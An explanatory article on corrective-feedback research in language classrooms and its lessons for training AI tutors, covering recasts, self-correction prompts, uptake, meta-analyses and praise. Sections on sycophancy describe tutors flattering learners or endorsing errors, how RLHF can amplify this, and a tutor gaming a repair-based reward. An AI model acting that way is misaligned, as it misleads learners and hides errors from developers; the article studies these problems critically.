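# Corrective feedback research and the training of candid AI tutors

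## What is corrective feedback, and why does it matter for AI tutors?

Corrective feedback is any response that tells a learner, or hints, that something they said or wrote was wrong. Researchers on second-language learning have studied it since the 1970s by recording teachers at work and by comparing groups of learners who received different kinds of correction. Psychologists have separately studied how praise affects children and students. Both lines of research now matter for software because many students practise with AI tutors, which are programs that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Developers can train a tutor to change how often and how openly it corrects students, and how much it praises them. To choose sensibly, they need to know how learners respond to each of these changes.

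### One error and several replies

Suppose a learner of English tells an AI tutor, "Yesterday I go to the museum with my sister." The meaning is clear, but the verb is wrong. The tutor might reply "Lovely! Your English is excellent" and ask about the paintings. It might use the right verb in an ordinary reply, or say that "go" should be "went". It might also ask the learner to try again, or explain how the English past tense works.

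The usual way of sorting such replies comes from a Montreal study, Lyster and Ranta's *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake* (1997). The study analysed recordings of four French immersion classes, where children who mostly speak another language at home take subjects such as science in French, and found that teachers used six types of corrective feedback. Recent software research still uses several of these types. For example, *SLA-LENS* (2026), a scheme for analysing transcripts of language classes, has labels for recast, explicit correction and elicitation.

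| Type | A reply to "Yesterday I go to the museum" | Signals an error? | Gives the right form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | "Oh, you went to the museum! What did you see?" | Perhaps | Yes |
| Explicit correction | "Not 'go'. You should say 'went'." | Yes | Yes |
| Elicitation | "Yesterday I…?" | Yes | No |
| Clarification request | "Sorry?" | Yes, though the learner may think the tutor misheard | No |
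| Metalinguistic feedback | "Is 'go' the past tense?" | Yes | No |
| Repetition | "Yesterday I *go*?" | Yes | No |

The table omits the reply that only praises because it is not corrective feedback. Explaining the rule has no row either, because its type depends on whether the tutor also gives the correct form. "You're talking about yesterday, so you need the past tense" is metalinguistic feedback, meaning a comment or question about the language itself. If the tutor adds "so it's 'went'", Lyster and Ranta count the whole reply as explicit correction. A small change in wording can also separate metalinguistic feedback from elicitation. "Do we say that in English?" is metalinguistic feedback, while "How do we say that in English?" is elicitation because the tutor is asking directly for the correct form.

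Elicitation, clarification requests, metalinguistic feedback and repetition all leave the learner to find the answer. Lyster and Mori (2006), in *Interactional Feedback and Instructional Counterbalance*, call these four "prompts". AI developers use the same word for the text they give a model, so "self-correction prompt" is a clearer name for the teaching move, and the developers' text can be called an "instruction".

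Types of corrective feedback differ in the information they give the learner. *Oral Feedback in Classroom SLA* (Lyster and Saito, 2010) distinguishes positive evidence, which shows what is right in the language, from negative evidence, which shows that something is wrong. Explicit correction supplies both, while a self-correction prompt supplies only negative evidence. A recast supplies positive evidence, but it supplies negative evidence only if the learner notices that the tutor has changed something. The learner may not notice, because teachers also repeat correct sentences to show that they are listening.

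A recast can also hide the correction by changing words that weren't wrong. *Concept Tokens* (2026), which reports an experiment on recasting by an AI English tutor, allows a recast to improve the learner's answer as well as correct it. In one of its examples, the learner says "she slim" and the tutor answers "She's slender." The tutor adds the missing verb but also replaces "slim", which was fine, and nothing in the reply shows the learner which change was the correction.

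All of this concerns the form of what learners say. Lyster and Ranta deliberately left out errors of content, so they recorded no error when a pupil gave the wrong year for the invention of a chocolate biscuit and the teacher said no. The categories fit less well in mathematics or science, where the content is usually what needs correcting. A recast of the museum sentence keeps the learner's meaning and corrects the wording. But if a pupil says that seven eights are 54 and the tutor answers "Right, 56, so what comes next?", the tutor has replaced the pupil's claim with a different one. That feedback may still be useful, but a finding about recasts in French won't necessarily apply to it.

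### Uptake, repair and learning

Lyster and Ranta use "uptake" for the learner's immediate reaction to corrective feedback, whether or not it fixes the error. Uptake that does fix the error is called "repair". After the recast above, the learner might repeat "went" or use it in a longer sentence ("I went to the museum and saw a mummy"). After "Yesterday I…?" the learner might come up with "went" unaided, which is self-repair, or in a classroom another pupil might supply it. Uptake often leaves the error unrepaired, as when a learner says "yes", hesitates, makes the same error again, or tries "goed". There may also be no uptake, sometimes because the tutor has left no room for it. For example, a tutor who says "Oh, you went to the museum! What did you see?" corrects the verb but asks about the visit before the learner can respond to the correction.

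A learner who has just heard the right form can repeat it but can no longer produce it unaided, so under these definitions a recast or an explicit correction cannot lead to self-repair. The definitions themselves therefore bias any classroom count of self-repairs in favour of self-correction prompts.

A learner can repair an error without learning from the correction. Lyster and Mori describe a strong consensus among researchers that uptake alone does not show learning. A learner may say "went" on Monday because the tutor has just said it, then say "go" again on Thursday. To find out whether the effect of correction lasts, researchers use a delayed post-test, which learners take without help some weeks after the teaching.

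They usually report the result as an effect size, written *d*: the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. Suppose a class whose teacher corrected errors averages 75 on a test, a similar class without correction averages 70, and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a score from the average) is 10 points. Then

*d* = (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5.

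If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil in the corrected class did better than about 69% of the other class. With a standard deviation of 20, the same five points would give a *d* of only 0.25. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare studies that used different tests, which is how Lyster and Saito combine results from separate classrooms. The meaning of *d* also depends on which two averages are compared. Researchers also calculate it from one group's scores before and after teaching, and that figure includes everything else the learners picked up in between.

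### Kinds of praise

"Your English is excellent" is praise for the learner. In *Person Versus Process Praise and Criticism*, Kamins and Dweck (1999) distinguished this person praise from process praise, which is for how someone worked, and outcome praise, which is for what they produced. In their experiment with young children, the fixed wordings for person praise included "You're really good at this" and "I'm very proud of you". Outcome praise was "That's the right way to do it". Process praise was "You must have tried really hard" or "You found a good way to do it", the latter with a question about other ways that might work. Process praise thus covers effort and strategy, which Corpus and Good (2020) treat separately in *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*.

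Any of the three can be more than the work deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, turn that idea into a measurement. They score how much praise a reply contains, estimate how much the situation warrants, and take the difference:

excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted).

The amount of praise warranted rises with the quality of the work and falls with the ability expected of the person. Solving a simple sum earns a five-year-old some enthusiasm, but not an engineer. If a reply scores 0.8 for praise when 0.3 is warranted, the excess is 0.5. If it scores 0.1, the excess is zero, because the measure doesn't count too little praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not claim that one level of praise is right for everyone, since norms differ between cultures and settings. They also distinguish praise from sympathy. "I understand why you feel that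 way" is not praise because it evaluates nothing, while "That's correct" counts as minimal praise.

### Why training can favour agreeable replies

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim or a self-assessment when the situation calls for correction. A tutor can also flatter a learner without agreeing, for example by correcting "go" and calling the learner brilliant in the same reply.

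One suspected cause is preference tuning, which means training a model to produce the replies that human or AI raters prefer. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) describe its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already answer messages. Raters see pairs of replies to the same message and choose the one they like better. From many of these choices, the developers fit a reward, which gives each reply a score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one reply to the other. They then adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

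In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is how strongly the developers optimise for it, then rescales the results to add up to one. For the museum sentence, suppose the original model corrects the verb half the time and merely praises the learner the other half, and that raters prefer the praise in 60 comparisons out of 100, or by 1.5 to 1. With *β* = 1, the tuned model merely praises 60% of the time, matching the raters' preference. With *β* = 5, the odds rise to 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, and the model merely praises about 88% of the time, well above the raters' 60%.

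If the raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, the tuned model would correct 88% of the time. The result depends on which reply raters prefer, and they may sometimes prefer the agreeable one. Praise is pleasant to read, and learners who rate their own tutor can't easily penalise it for missing an error they didn't know they had made. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that when users are mostly right, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, but the model may still learn a general link between agreeing and scoring well, which does harm when a user is wrong. How often raters favour agreement is an empirical question, and the answer varies with who they are and what the developers ask them to judge.

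### What a candid tutor would do

A tutor is candid if it lets no important error pass as correct, gives only deserved praise, and keeps to a sound correction when the learner objects without new reasons. A candid tutor need not be harsh. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) want tutors to be "kind-but-correct" and to provide "corrective friction", meaning supportive feedback that exposes a misconception and repairs it. *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from their university, TUM in Munich, says a tutor should "protect the learner's confidence without protecting the misconception". On Kasneci and Kasneci's account, a tutor is sycophantic when a learner pushes for agreement and the tutor then endorses the mistake, or describes it so vaguely that the learner can no longer tell it was one. Warmth or caution alone does not make a reply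 sycophantic.

The learner may push back by appealing to authority ("my notes say I'm right") or to feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). Neither gives the tutor any reason to think that "go" was correct. But if the learner answers that English speakers often tell stories in the present tense ("So yesterday I go to the museum, and this man comes up to me…"), that is a new and fairly good reason. A candid tutor would concede the point and perhaps explain when the usage sounds natural.

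A candid tutor can also leave some errors uncorrected. *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) notes that human teachers giving written feedback choose which errors to target, how explicit to be and what form to use. The teachers Lyster and Ranta recorded let many errors go, yet Lyster and Ranta thought it probably undesirable for them to correct more often. A tutor can ignore a stray article while the learner is telling a story, or wait until the end to correct a verb, but it isn't being candid if it tells the learner that the sentence was perfect. The definition relies heavily on the word "important", and which errors are important depends on the lesson. Using "go" for "went" is a central error in a unit on the past tense but may be trivial in a conversation about Egyptian burial.

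A tutor that recasts a learner's sentence as "Oh, you went to the museum!" has not endorsed the error, but a learner who takes the reply for simple interest will still think the original sentence was fine. Whether recasts are candid enough therefore depends on whether learners notice the correction, which a definition can't settle.

Lyster and Ranta began from five questions that Hendrickson had asked in a 1978 review of the field: whether to correct learners' errors, when, which ones, how, and who should do it. Developers who build an AI tutor have chosen one answer to the last question, but they still have to answer the others precisely enough to reward a model for getting them right. Much of the evidence comes from human teachers, often in classrooms of children, whereas an AI tutor typically has a single learner and no classmate to call out the answer. It is unclear whether developers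 can work out from findings about human teachers what they should train an AI tutor to do.

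## What do learners do after a teacher corrects them?

In the best-known study of this question, Lyster and Ranta used lessons in Montreal to identify the six types of corrective feedback that researchers now use. They recorded how often the teachers used each type and what the pupils did next. Other researchers have since applied the same method to English, Japanese and German classes, so the settings can be compared.

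### Four French immersion classes

Lyster and Ranta analysed 27 lessons, totalling 18.3 hours, from three fourth-grade classes and one combined fourth- and fifth-grade class. The lessons covered science, social studies, mathematics and themes in French. Lyster and Ranta left out grammar lessons to see how teachers deal with errors when the class is talking about something else. The teachers knew that the researchers were interested in classroom interaction, but not that they were studying correction. Local language consultants had recommended the teachers to the researchers, who wanted classes with plenty of talk, so the sample was not random.

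For each faulty turn, the researchers noted whether the teacher responded to the error or carried on, whether a pupil reacted to the correction, and whether the reaction fixed the error. They also counted a pupil's use of English as an error if the teacher hadn't asked for it. Out of 3,268 pupil turns, 1,104 contained an error or still needed repair after an earlier attempt. The teachers gave corrective feedback on 686 of these (62%). Pupils reacted to 377 of the corrections and repaired the error in 184 cases, which is 27% of the corrections and only 17% of the faulty turns.

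| Type of feedback | Times used | Share of all feedback | Led to uptake | Led to repair | Repairs that pupils generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recast | 375 | 55% | 31% | 18% | 0 |
| Elicitation | 94 | 14% | 100% | 46% | 43 |
| Clarification request | 73 | 11% | 88% | 27% | 20 |
| Metalinguistic feedback | 58 | 8% | 86% | 45% | 26 |
| Explicit correction | 50 | 7% | 50% | 36% | 0 |
| Repetition | 36 | 5% | 78% | 31% | 11 |
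| All types | 686 | 100% | 55% | 27% | 100 |

The last column counts repairs in which the pupil or a classmate produced the right form without first hearing it from the teacher. Recasts led to more repairs than any other type, 66 of the 184, but only because the teachers used so many of them. In all 66 cases, the pupil was repeating what the teacher had just said. The zeros for recasts and explicit correction follow from the definitions, so they aren't evidence against either type.

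Of the four self-correction prompts, elicitation and metalinguistic feedback led to repair nearly half the time, while clarification requests and repetition of the error did so about three times in ten. A clarification request such as "Sorry?" gives a pupil little idea what to fix. Repetition worked better when combined with another type of feedback. In *The classroom and immersion pedagogy*, a talk on the same lessons, Lyster (1997) reported 52 such combinations, for example "Le chien peut court? Le chien peut…" ("The dog can runs? The dog can…"). Pupils repaired 54% of these errors, a higher rate than for any single type of feedback.

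Uptake differs partly because it would be odd for a pupil not to answer an elicitation, while a recast is usually a statement that needs no reply. When pupils did react, they repaired the error in 57% of cases after a recast and 46% after an elicitation, though copying the correct form is easier than coming up with it.

Whether learners repair an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Negotiation of Form, Recasts, and Explicit Correction in Relation to Error Types*, Lyster classified 921 errors from these lessons. The teachers tended to recast errors of grammar and pronunciation, and to use self-correction prompts when a pupil chose the wrong word. These prompts led to immediate repair more often than recasts or explicit correction did for vocabulary and grammar, but not for pronunciation, where recasts worked well. One likely reason is that a pupil who mispronounces a word needs to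 hear the correct pronunciation, which a prompt doesn't provide.

Lyster and Ranta found that none of the six types of feedback stopped the flow of the lessons, including the self-correction prompts that teachers may avoid for fear of interrupting the conversation. The pupils seemed to expect correction.

### Why learners miss recasts

*Recasts, Repetition, and Ambiguity in L2 Classroom Discourse* (Lyster, 1998) compared 377 recasts with teachers' repetitions of correct sentences. According to Lyster's talk, recasts followed 11% of pupil turns and repetitions of correct sentences followed 19%. Pupils could not tell from the form of a teacher's reply whether it was a correction, because recasts and repetitions took similar forms. About 85% of each were statements and the rest were questions, and nearly four fifths of each restated the pupil's words without adding anything.

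Pupils could not tell from the teachers' approval whether their French was right. Words such as "oui", "OK" and "très bien" came with about a quarter of recasts, and with about the same share of repetitions of correct sentences and of turns in which the teacher let an error pass. Lyster also counted a wider group of reinforcing moves, which included praise, simple agreement and comments on the language. The teachers made 45% of these straight after an error and 36% after a pupil had repaired one.

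Immersion teachers who praised faulty French were approving of what the pupils meant, because they were teaching science and social studies in French. Lyster's *Form in immersion classroom discourse* quotes a lesson about a drop of water called Perlette, who meets a fish. The teacher asks what happens to the fish. One pupil answers "Il va la boire" ("It's going to drink her"), and the teacher says no because the French is good but the pupil has the story wrong. Another says that the fish is "une ami de elle", which is faulty French for "a friend of hers", and the teacher replies "Oui, c'est ça" ("Yes, that's right") before rewording it as "they're friends". A child listening for clues about French would have drawn the wrong conclusion from both replies. An AI tutor that opens every message with "Great!" creates the same difficulty unless it makes clear what it is praising.

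However, something must have helped the pupils tell recasts from the teachers' repetitions of correct sentences, because they reacted to 31% of recasts and only 5% of repetitions. Lyster suggests that the teachers may have paused longer after a recast or looked at the pupil, which the audio recordings could not capture. A tutor that works through text cannot signal a correction by looking at the learner.

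Silence is only indirect evidence that a learner has missed a correction, so some researchers have asked learners directly. In *How Do Learners Perceive Interactional Feedback?*, Mackey, Gass and McDonough (2000) studied 17 adults at an American university, ten learning English and seven learning Italian, all at beginner or lower-intermediate level. Each learner did a speaking task with a native or near-native speaker who gave feedback on their errors. Afterwards, the learners watched a video of the conversation and described what they had been thinking at the time. They were fairly accurate about feedback on vocabulary, meaning and pronunciation, but they generally did not realise when feedback was about grammar.

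One of the conversations suggests a reason. A learner describes a "base" of flowers, and it takes the interviewer several attempts to work out that he means a vase. The mispronunciation held up the conversation, so both of them had to deal with it. Many grammatical slips leave the meaning clear. In "Yesterday I go to the museum", "yesterday" gives the time, so neither speaker has to deal with the verb. The study was small and relied on learners' memories of their own thoughts, but its one-to-one conversations are closer to AI tutoring than a class of 25 children is.

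Two earlier classroom studies of adults had similar results. Mackey and colleagues describe work by Roberts, who showed three students of Japanese a video of their own 50-minute lesson and asked them to note each correction. All three missed more than half of the corrections, and they could say what had been wrong in at most a quarter of cases. Panova and Lyster (2002), in *Patterns of Corrective Feedback and Uptake in an Adult ESL Classroom*, describe a study by Slimani, who asked young adults to list the language points they had noticed in their English lessons. The students left out 36% of the items that the class had focused on. Most of these were corrections in which the teacher had reworded the student's sentence without comment.

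Philp's experiment, which Mackey and colleagues also summarise, tested whether learners could repeat a recast, while Roberts and Mackey and colleagues asked whether learners realised they had been corrected. In one-to-one sessions, 33 learners of English heard a recast whenever they formed a question wrongly, and after some of the recasts a sound told them to repeat what they had just heard. They repeated more than 70% of these accurately, and the advanced learners did best. So learners can take in the words of a recast, at least when they know they may have to repeat them. This doesn't contradict the earlier findings, because learners can repeat a recast without realising that the speaker has corrected them.

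### How the pattern changes with the setting

Lyster and Mori compared the Montreal French lessons with 14.8 hours of lessons from three Japanese immersion classes in the United States, where English-speaking children spent about half the school day in Japanese. Panova and Lyster analysed ten hours of recordings from an English class in Montreal for 25 adults, most of them from Haiti and near beginner level. The figures for the French classes below differ slightly from those above because Lyster and Mori recounted the data. The adults' figure in the last column comes from adding up Panova and Lyster's counts for the four self-correction prompts.

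| Setting | Recasts as share of feedback | Uptake after recasts | Repair after recasts | Repair after self-correction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French immersion, children | 54% | 32% | 19% | 38% |
| Japanese immersion, children | 65% | 72% | 50% | 42% |
| English, adults | 55% | 40% | 13% | 37% |

Teachers in all three settings relied mainly on recasts. Learners repaired errors at similar rates across settings when prompted to correct themselves, but their responses to recasts varied widely. In the Japanese classes, pupils responded to recasts and explicit correction in almost the same way, repairing their errors half the time after each. Developers of AI tutors therefore cannot assume a fixed rate of uptake for recasts.

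Lyster and Mori trace the difference to classroom habits. The Japanese classes spent 17% of their time on choral repetition, in which the whole class says a phrase back to the teacher, and the French classes spent none. Children who regularly repeat after the teacher are likely to repeat a recast as well. Lyster and Mori think the Japanese pupils were also more alert to form, perhaps because Japanese is so unlike English and the pupils rarely heard it outside school. This second explanation is speculative, and it fits poorly with their finding that the French classes spent 32% of their time mainly on language itself, compared with 7% in the Japanese classes. There were only two Japanese teachers, so their personal styles could account for some of the gap. And if the pupils had acquired a habit of repeating, their high uptake is weaker evidence that they had noticed their errors.

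Lyster and Mori derive their counterbalance hypothesis from this comparison. They expect correction to help most when it draws learners' attention away from the class's usual focus. In a class focused on meaning, self-correction prompts should help more because they make learners think about form. In a class with plenty of drilling, learners already watch their form, so recasts can correct them while keeping the conversation going. On this view, a tutor that chats about museums ought to use self-correction prompts more than one that runs pronunciation drills. But Lyster and Mori proposed the hypothesis to explain these results, so the same results can't also serve as a test of it.

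Panova and Lyster expected adults to react to recasts more than children do, because adults set out more deliberately to learn. The adults' 40% in the table seems to offer modest support only because Panova and Lyster counted recasts more narrowly than Lyster and Ranta did. When a student spoke French and the teacher gave the English, Panova and Lyster recorded a translation, whereas Lyster and Ranta recorded a recast. The adults reacted to only 21% of translations. Counting these as recasts lowers the adults' uptake to 34% and their repair to 10%, which is no better than the children's results.

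Class averages can also hide large differences between learners. One man in the adult class, who spoke more than most and was probably more proficient, produced 53% of all the repairs that followed recasts. The other 24 students together made very few. After the first observed lesson, he had asked the teacher why she didn't correct his errors, and she told him that she had to attend to the other students too. Panova and Lyster take his responses as a sign that proficient learners recognise recasts as corrections more readily than beginners do. He is only one student, but other researchers have suggested the same. If so, the near-beginners who heard most of this teacher's recasts were the least able to recognise them.

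### Does uptake show learning?

Uptake is convenient to study because it appears in the transcript seconds after the correction. Lyster has written that in the Montreal project uptake counted "neither as a sign of learning nor as a requirement for learning". In *Assessing the effectiveness of interactional feedback for L2 acquisition*, Nassaji (2020) describes how to judge whether feedback works as a central and challenging question. Researchers have used various measures, each with its own problems.

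The Japanese pupils were trained in choral repetition, so some of them quite possibly repeated corrections without understanding them. Simple acknowledgement also counts as uptake, so a pupil who says "oui" to a recast is counted whether or not she knows what the teacher changed.

A learner can also say nothing after a correction and still learn from it. Mackey and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mackey in which learners who took an active part in conversations later used more advanced structures. The improvement appeared in delayed tests, not immediately. The experiment covered conversation in general, not correction alone, but it gives a reason to doubt that what learners say in the next few seconds shows everything they have gained.

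Sometimes the learner has no chance to reply. When corrections in the Montreal lessons led to no uptake, the teacher moved on in 75% of cases and a pupil did in the other 25%. Lyster and Ranta don't divide these figures by type of feedback, but most of the corrections without uptake were recasts. If the 75% held for recasts too, the teachers carried on after about 195 of their 375 recasts, and pupils reacted to 115 of the remaining 180, or 64%, which is twice the published rate. The true figure could be lower, since a teacher may have waited for a reply before moving on, but low uptake is partly due to teachers not giving pupils time to respond.

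Even a pupil with time to reply may have no reason to. Lyster and Mori quote a boy describing a family visit to the Biodôme in Montreal. He says his grandmother "a jamais allé" there, which uses the wrong auxiliary verb. The teacher supplies "Elle était jamais allée" ("She had never gone"), and he carries on with his story. The teacher had already finished the correction, so repeating it would have added nothing to the conversation. In this case, though, the correction does seem to have failed, because he makes a similar mistake in his next sentence, "on a allé."

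Some evidence links uptake to learning. Lyster and Mori review several studies that compared learners' immediate reactions with their later progress. McDonough found that learners who repaired their own errors after clarification requests made more progress. In Loewen's study of adults learning English, repeating a recast was the best indicator of later learning. Havranek and Cesnik found that recasts were the least effective type of feedback when learners did not repeat them. In a laboratory study, however, Mackey and Philp found that repeating a recast might be unrelated to later development.

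Even the favourable results are correlations. A learner who is quicker or more advanced, like the man in the Montreal English class, will probably repeat more recasts and also do better on a later test. Making the other students repeat recasts would not necessarily help them catch up with him. Uptake may be a useful sign of attention without causing learning.

The comparison between types of feedback has another weakness. Teachers choose which type to use, and they may elicit an answer mainly when they think the learner knows it. Lyster and Ranta describe an exchange from another immersion class in which a pupil calls the closing of a letter "la chose en bas" ("the thing at the bottom"). The teacher repeats the phrase with emphasis, and the pupil replies "La salutation finale". As they point out, the pupil already knew the proper term and only needed prompting, so his repair is not evidence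 that he learned anything from the correction.

The figures for individual teachers fit this explanation. One of the four Montreal teachers had pupils who had been learning in French since first grade. Recasts made up 39% of her feedback, compared with 60% to 68% for the other three, and 70% of her corrections led to uptake, compared with 50% or less for theirs. Her pupils may have responded more because she chose better types of feedback, or she may have chosen those types because her pupils could respond. Lyster and Ranta favour fitting feedback to proficiency, and Lyster adds that a teacher can't push beginners to produce what they don't yet know. Panova and Lyster's teacher, whose students were near-beginners, used elicitation only 15 times in ten hours, and it led to repair 11 times (73%). These numbers are tiny, but they fit a teacher who used elicitation only when she thought her students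 could produce the answer.

A teacher who could always tell when pupils already knew the right answer, and elicited corrections only then, would get a repair every time, even if elicitation taught them nothing. An AI tutor might settle on the same strategy if developers rewarded it for repairs.

Finding a form they already half know may still help learners. Lyster and Ranta argue that it makes the form easier to retrieve next time, and that learners who have to find an answer confront their errors more actively than those who hear it. If so, a learner who finds "went" after a hint on Monday should be more likely to say it unaided on Thursday than one who only heard it. To test this, researchers have to choose which type of correction each learner receives, instead of leaving the choice to the teacher, and then test all the learners later.

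## Which kinds of correction lead to lasting learning?

In *Implicit and Explicit Corrective Feedback and the Acquisition of L2 Grammar*, Ellis, Loewen and Erlam (2006) decided in advance how a teacher would correct each class and tested the students again about two weeks later. Other researchers have run dozens of similar experiments, and several have pooled the results. Most of them conclude that correction helps, but they disagree about which type helps most, and some doubt that the types can sensibly be compared.

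### An hour of the past tense

The students were 34 adults, mostly from East Asia, in three lower-intermediate classes at a private language school in New Zealand. Ellis and colleagues chose the regular past tense ending, "-ed", because students at this level tend to know the rule without using it. In the pre-tests, the students judged about 75% of the past tense sentences correctly on a written test, but got only 30% right when speaking.

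Two of the classes, with 12 students each, spent a total of one hour on speaking tasks over two days. On the first day, groups of three read a short story, handed it back and retold it from pictures and a list of verbs, beginning "Yesterday, Joe and Bill…". On the second day, they described a character's day off while their classmates put pictures in order. One of the researchers taught both classes and corrected errors in the past tense. In the recast class, a student who said "they follow follow follow him" heard "Followed". The other class received metalinguistic feedback, one of the four self-correction prompts. A student who said "He kiss her" heard "Kiss—you need past tense" and had to supply "kissed" alone. The third class, of ten students, had its usual lessons and did not do the tasks.

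The main test was oral. Students heard statements such as "An American invent Microsoft Word", marked whether they agreed, and repeated each in correct English. They had to speak immediately while thinking about whether the statement was true, so Ellis and colleagues argue that the test mainly measures implicit knowledge, which learners use without consciously applying a rule. The written test gave students time to think and was meant to measure explicit knowledge, which they can apply deliberately.

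| Class | Oral score before | One day after | About two weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 24% | 36% | 44% |
| Metalinguistic feedback | 39% | 50% | 69% |
| Usual lessons | 25% | 32% | 33% |

One day after the lessons, the classes did not differ significantly once Ellis and colleagues had allowed for pre-test scores. Two weeks after the lessons, the metalinguistic class scored significantly higher than both others, although the recast class had received more corrections (52 against 40). On verbs that had not come up in the tasks, the metalinguistic class had improved from 32% to 63% and the recast class from 23% to 35%, while the third class stayed at 27%. The students who had to work from a clue therefore seem to have learned a pattern and not just a list of words.

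Ellis and colleagues suggest that the clue made students more aware of the gap between what they had said and what they should have said, and that this awareness helped them keep learning. Researchers who tested only the next day would have found no difference between recasts and metalinguistic feedback.

The result is less decisive than the final scores suggest. The metalinguistic class began 15 points ahead of the recast class and gained about 30 points, while the recast class gained about 20. The test had 12 statements on the past tense, so the difference in gains is roughly one more correct sentence per student. Only one class received each type of feedback, so other differences between the two classes could have affected the scores. The third class did none of the speaking tasks, so practice could account for part of the others' lead over it.

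The two corrections also differed in two ways. A teacher who says "You need past tense" openly tells the student that something is wrong and leaves the student to find the answer. A teacher who says "Followed" gives the answer without openly saying that anything is wrong. Ellis and colleagues present the experiment as showing that explicit feedback works better than implicit feedback, while Lyster and Saito count it as a comparison between self-correction prompts and recasts. A fourth class that heard "Not 'follow', 'followed'" would have helped to separate the two explanations.

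### Pooling the classroom experiments

Lyster and Saito's meta-analysis averaged the effect sizes from 15 classroom studies with 827 learners in all. Learners who received correction did better on later tests than those who did not, with an average effect size (*d*) of 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average corrected learner outscored about 77% of the uncorrected ones.

Lyster and Saito then calculated two averages for each type, one comparing learners with a control group (between groups) and one comparing them with their own earlier scores (within groups). The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each average.

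| Type of correction | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recasts | 0.53 (0.32 to 0.74) | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.86) |
| Self-correction prompts | 0.83 (0.56 to 1.10) | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.39) |
| Explicit correction | 0.84 (0.57 to 1.11) | 0.60 (0.23 to 0.97) |

All three types of correction helped. In the between-group column, the intervals overlap, so chance could explain why recasts come last. In the within-group column, self-correction prompts beat recasts by more than chance would easily explain. Neither column shows a clear difference between explicit correction and either of the other two types.

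The within-group figures overstate the effect of correction, because even the control groups improved by 0.39 from one test to the next. The between-group figures don't adjust for differences that existed before the correction began. In the New Zealand experiment, for example, the metalinguistic class was already ahead of the third class on the oral test by a *d* of about 0.87, based on the averages and spreads that Ellis and colleagues report.

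The figures for explicit correction come mostly from unusual lessons. In four of the six studies, teachers used a "garden path" technique, in which they deliberately led students into an error. They then wrote the wrong form on the board, crossed it out, wrote the right one, said it aloud and briefly explained it. This is very different from a tutor saying "Not 'go', 'went'" in the middle of a conversation. Only three studies contributed to the within-group figure.

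The intervals are probably also too narrow, because Lyster and Saito took 43 between-group effect sizes from the 15 studies, and results from the same learners tend to be correlated. Two of the studies also tested the same New Zealand students. Lyster and Saito list their repeated use of single studies as a limitation and call their results tentative.

Across 15 studies, the benefit of correction showed no sign of fading. The average between-group effect was 0.63 on tests within a week and 0.84 on tests two to six weeks later. Part of that rise may be due to which studies included a later test, since all 15 had an early test but only ten had a later one. In all but one of the studies, researchers had also picked particular forms and designed tasks that made learners use them, so the results provide little evidence about a tutor that corrects whatever errors come up.

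The averages for each type of correction combine early and late tests, so they don't show which type leads to the most lasting learning. *Differential Effects of Prompts and Recasts in Form-Focused Instruction*, a 2004 experiment by Lyster and one of the 15, comes closer to showing this. French immersion pupils aged 10 and 11 had lessons on grammatical gender with recasts, self-correction prompts, or no correction, while a control group had no such lessons. According to Ellis and colleagues, all the pupils took four tests and repeated them eight weeks later. The prompt group beat the control group in all eight comparisons, the recast group in five, and the group with lessons but no correction in four. However, the difference between the prompt and recast groups was not statistically significant.

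### Why other reviews give different answers

An earlier meta-analysis by Mackey and Goo (2007) gives recasts a much better result, with an average *d* of 0.96. Lyster and Saito attribute the difference to the choice of studies, because 15 of the studies of correction in that review took place in laboratories and only five in classrooms. Mackey and Goo themselves found larger effects in laboratories:

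| Setting | Soon after teaching | Long after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Classroom | 0.57 | 0.76 |

In a laboratory, a researcher can correct the same error in the same way every time, often with one learner, which a teacher with 25 pupils can't do. An AI tutor is like the researcher in this respect, so the higher figures might be more relevant to it. But a volunteer sitting opposite a researcher may listen more closely than someone practising alone on a phone.

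Li (2010), in *The Effectiveness of Corrective Feedback in SLA*, pooled 33 studies, including 11 doctoral dissertations. Journals are more likely to publish studies with significant results, so a review that leaves out unpublished work, like Lyster and Saito's, could overstate the effect of feedback. However, Li found no larger effects in the published studies than in the dissertations. Feedback had a medium overall effect that lasted, but the effect of implicit feedback held up better over time than that of explicit feedback.

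Li's finding can be consistent with the New Zealand experiment, where the advantage of the more explicit correction appeared only after two weeks, because the two studies measured different things. Li averaged over many kinds of implicit and explicit feedback, while Ellis and colleagues tested one kind of each on a rule that students already knew. Explicit feedback can be a clue, a full explanation or the right answer, and implicit feedback can be a recast or a puzzled "Sorry?", so an average is hard to turn into advice about any one of them.

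Miller and Pan (2016), in *The Effectiveness of Explicit Corrective Feedback in the Second Language Classroom*, found only a small effect for explicit oral correction and could not confirm that it lasted. Schenck (2022), in *How Selection of a Target Feature Impacts Corrective Feedback*, pooled 13 studies of Chinese learners of English, some on speech and some on writing, and found effect sizes from about zero to a barely plausible 4.35. Results differed widely even between similar experiments. In one, where Chinese university students practised the past tense, self-correction prompts had an effect of 1.24 and recasts 0.86. In another, on the past tense and questions, the figures were −0.01 and 0.08. Because results vary this much, the average effect is a poor guide to how well correction will work in a particular classroom.

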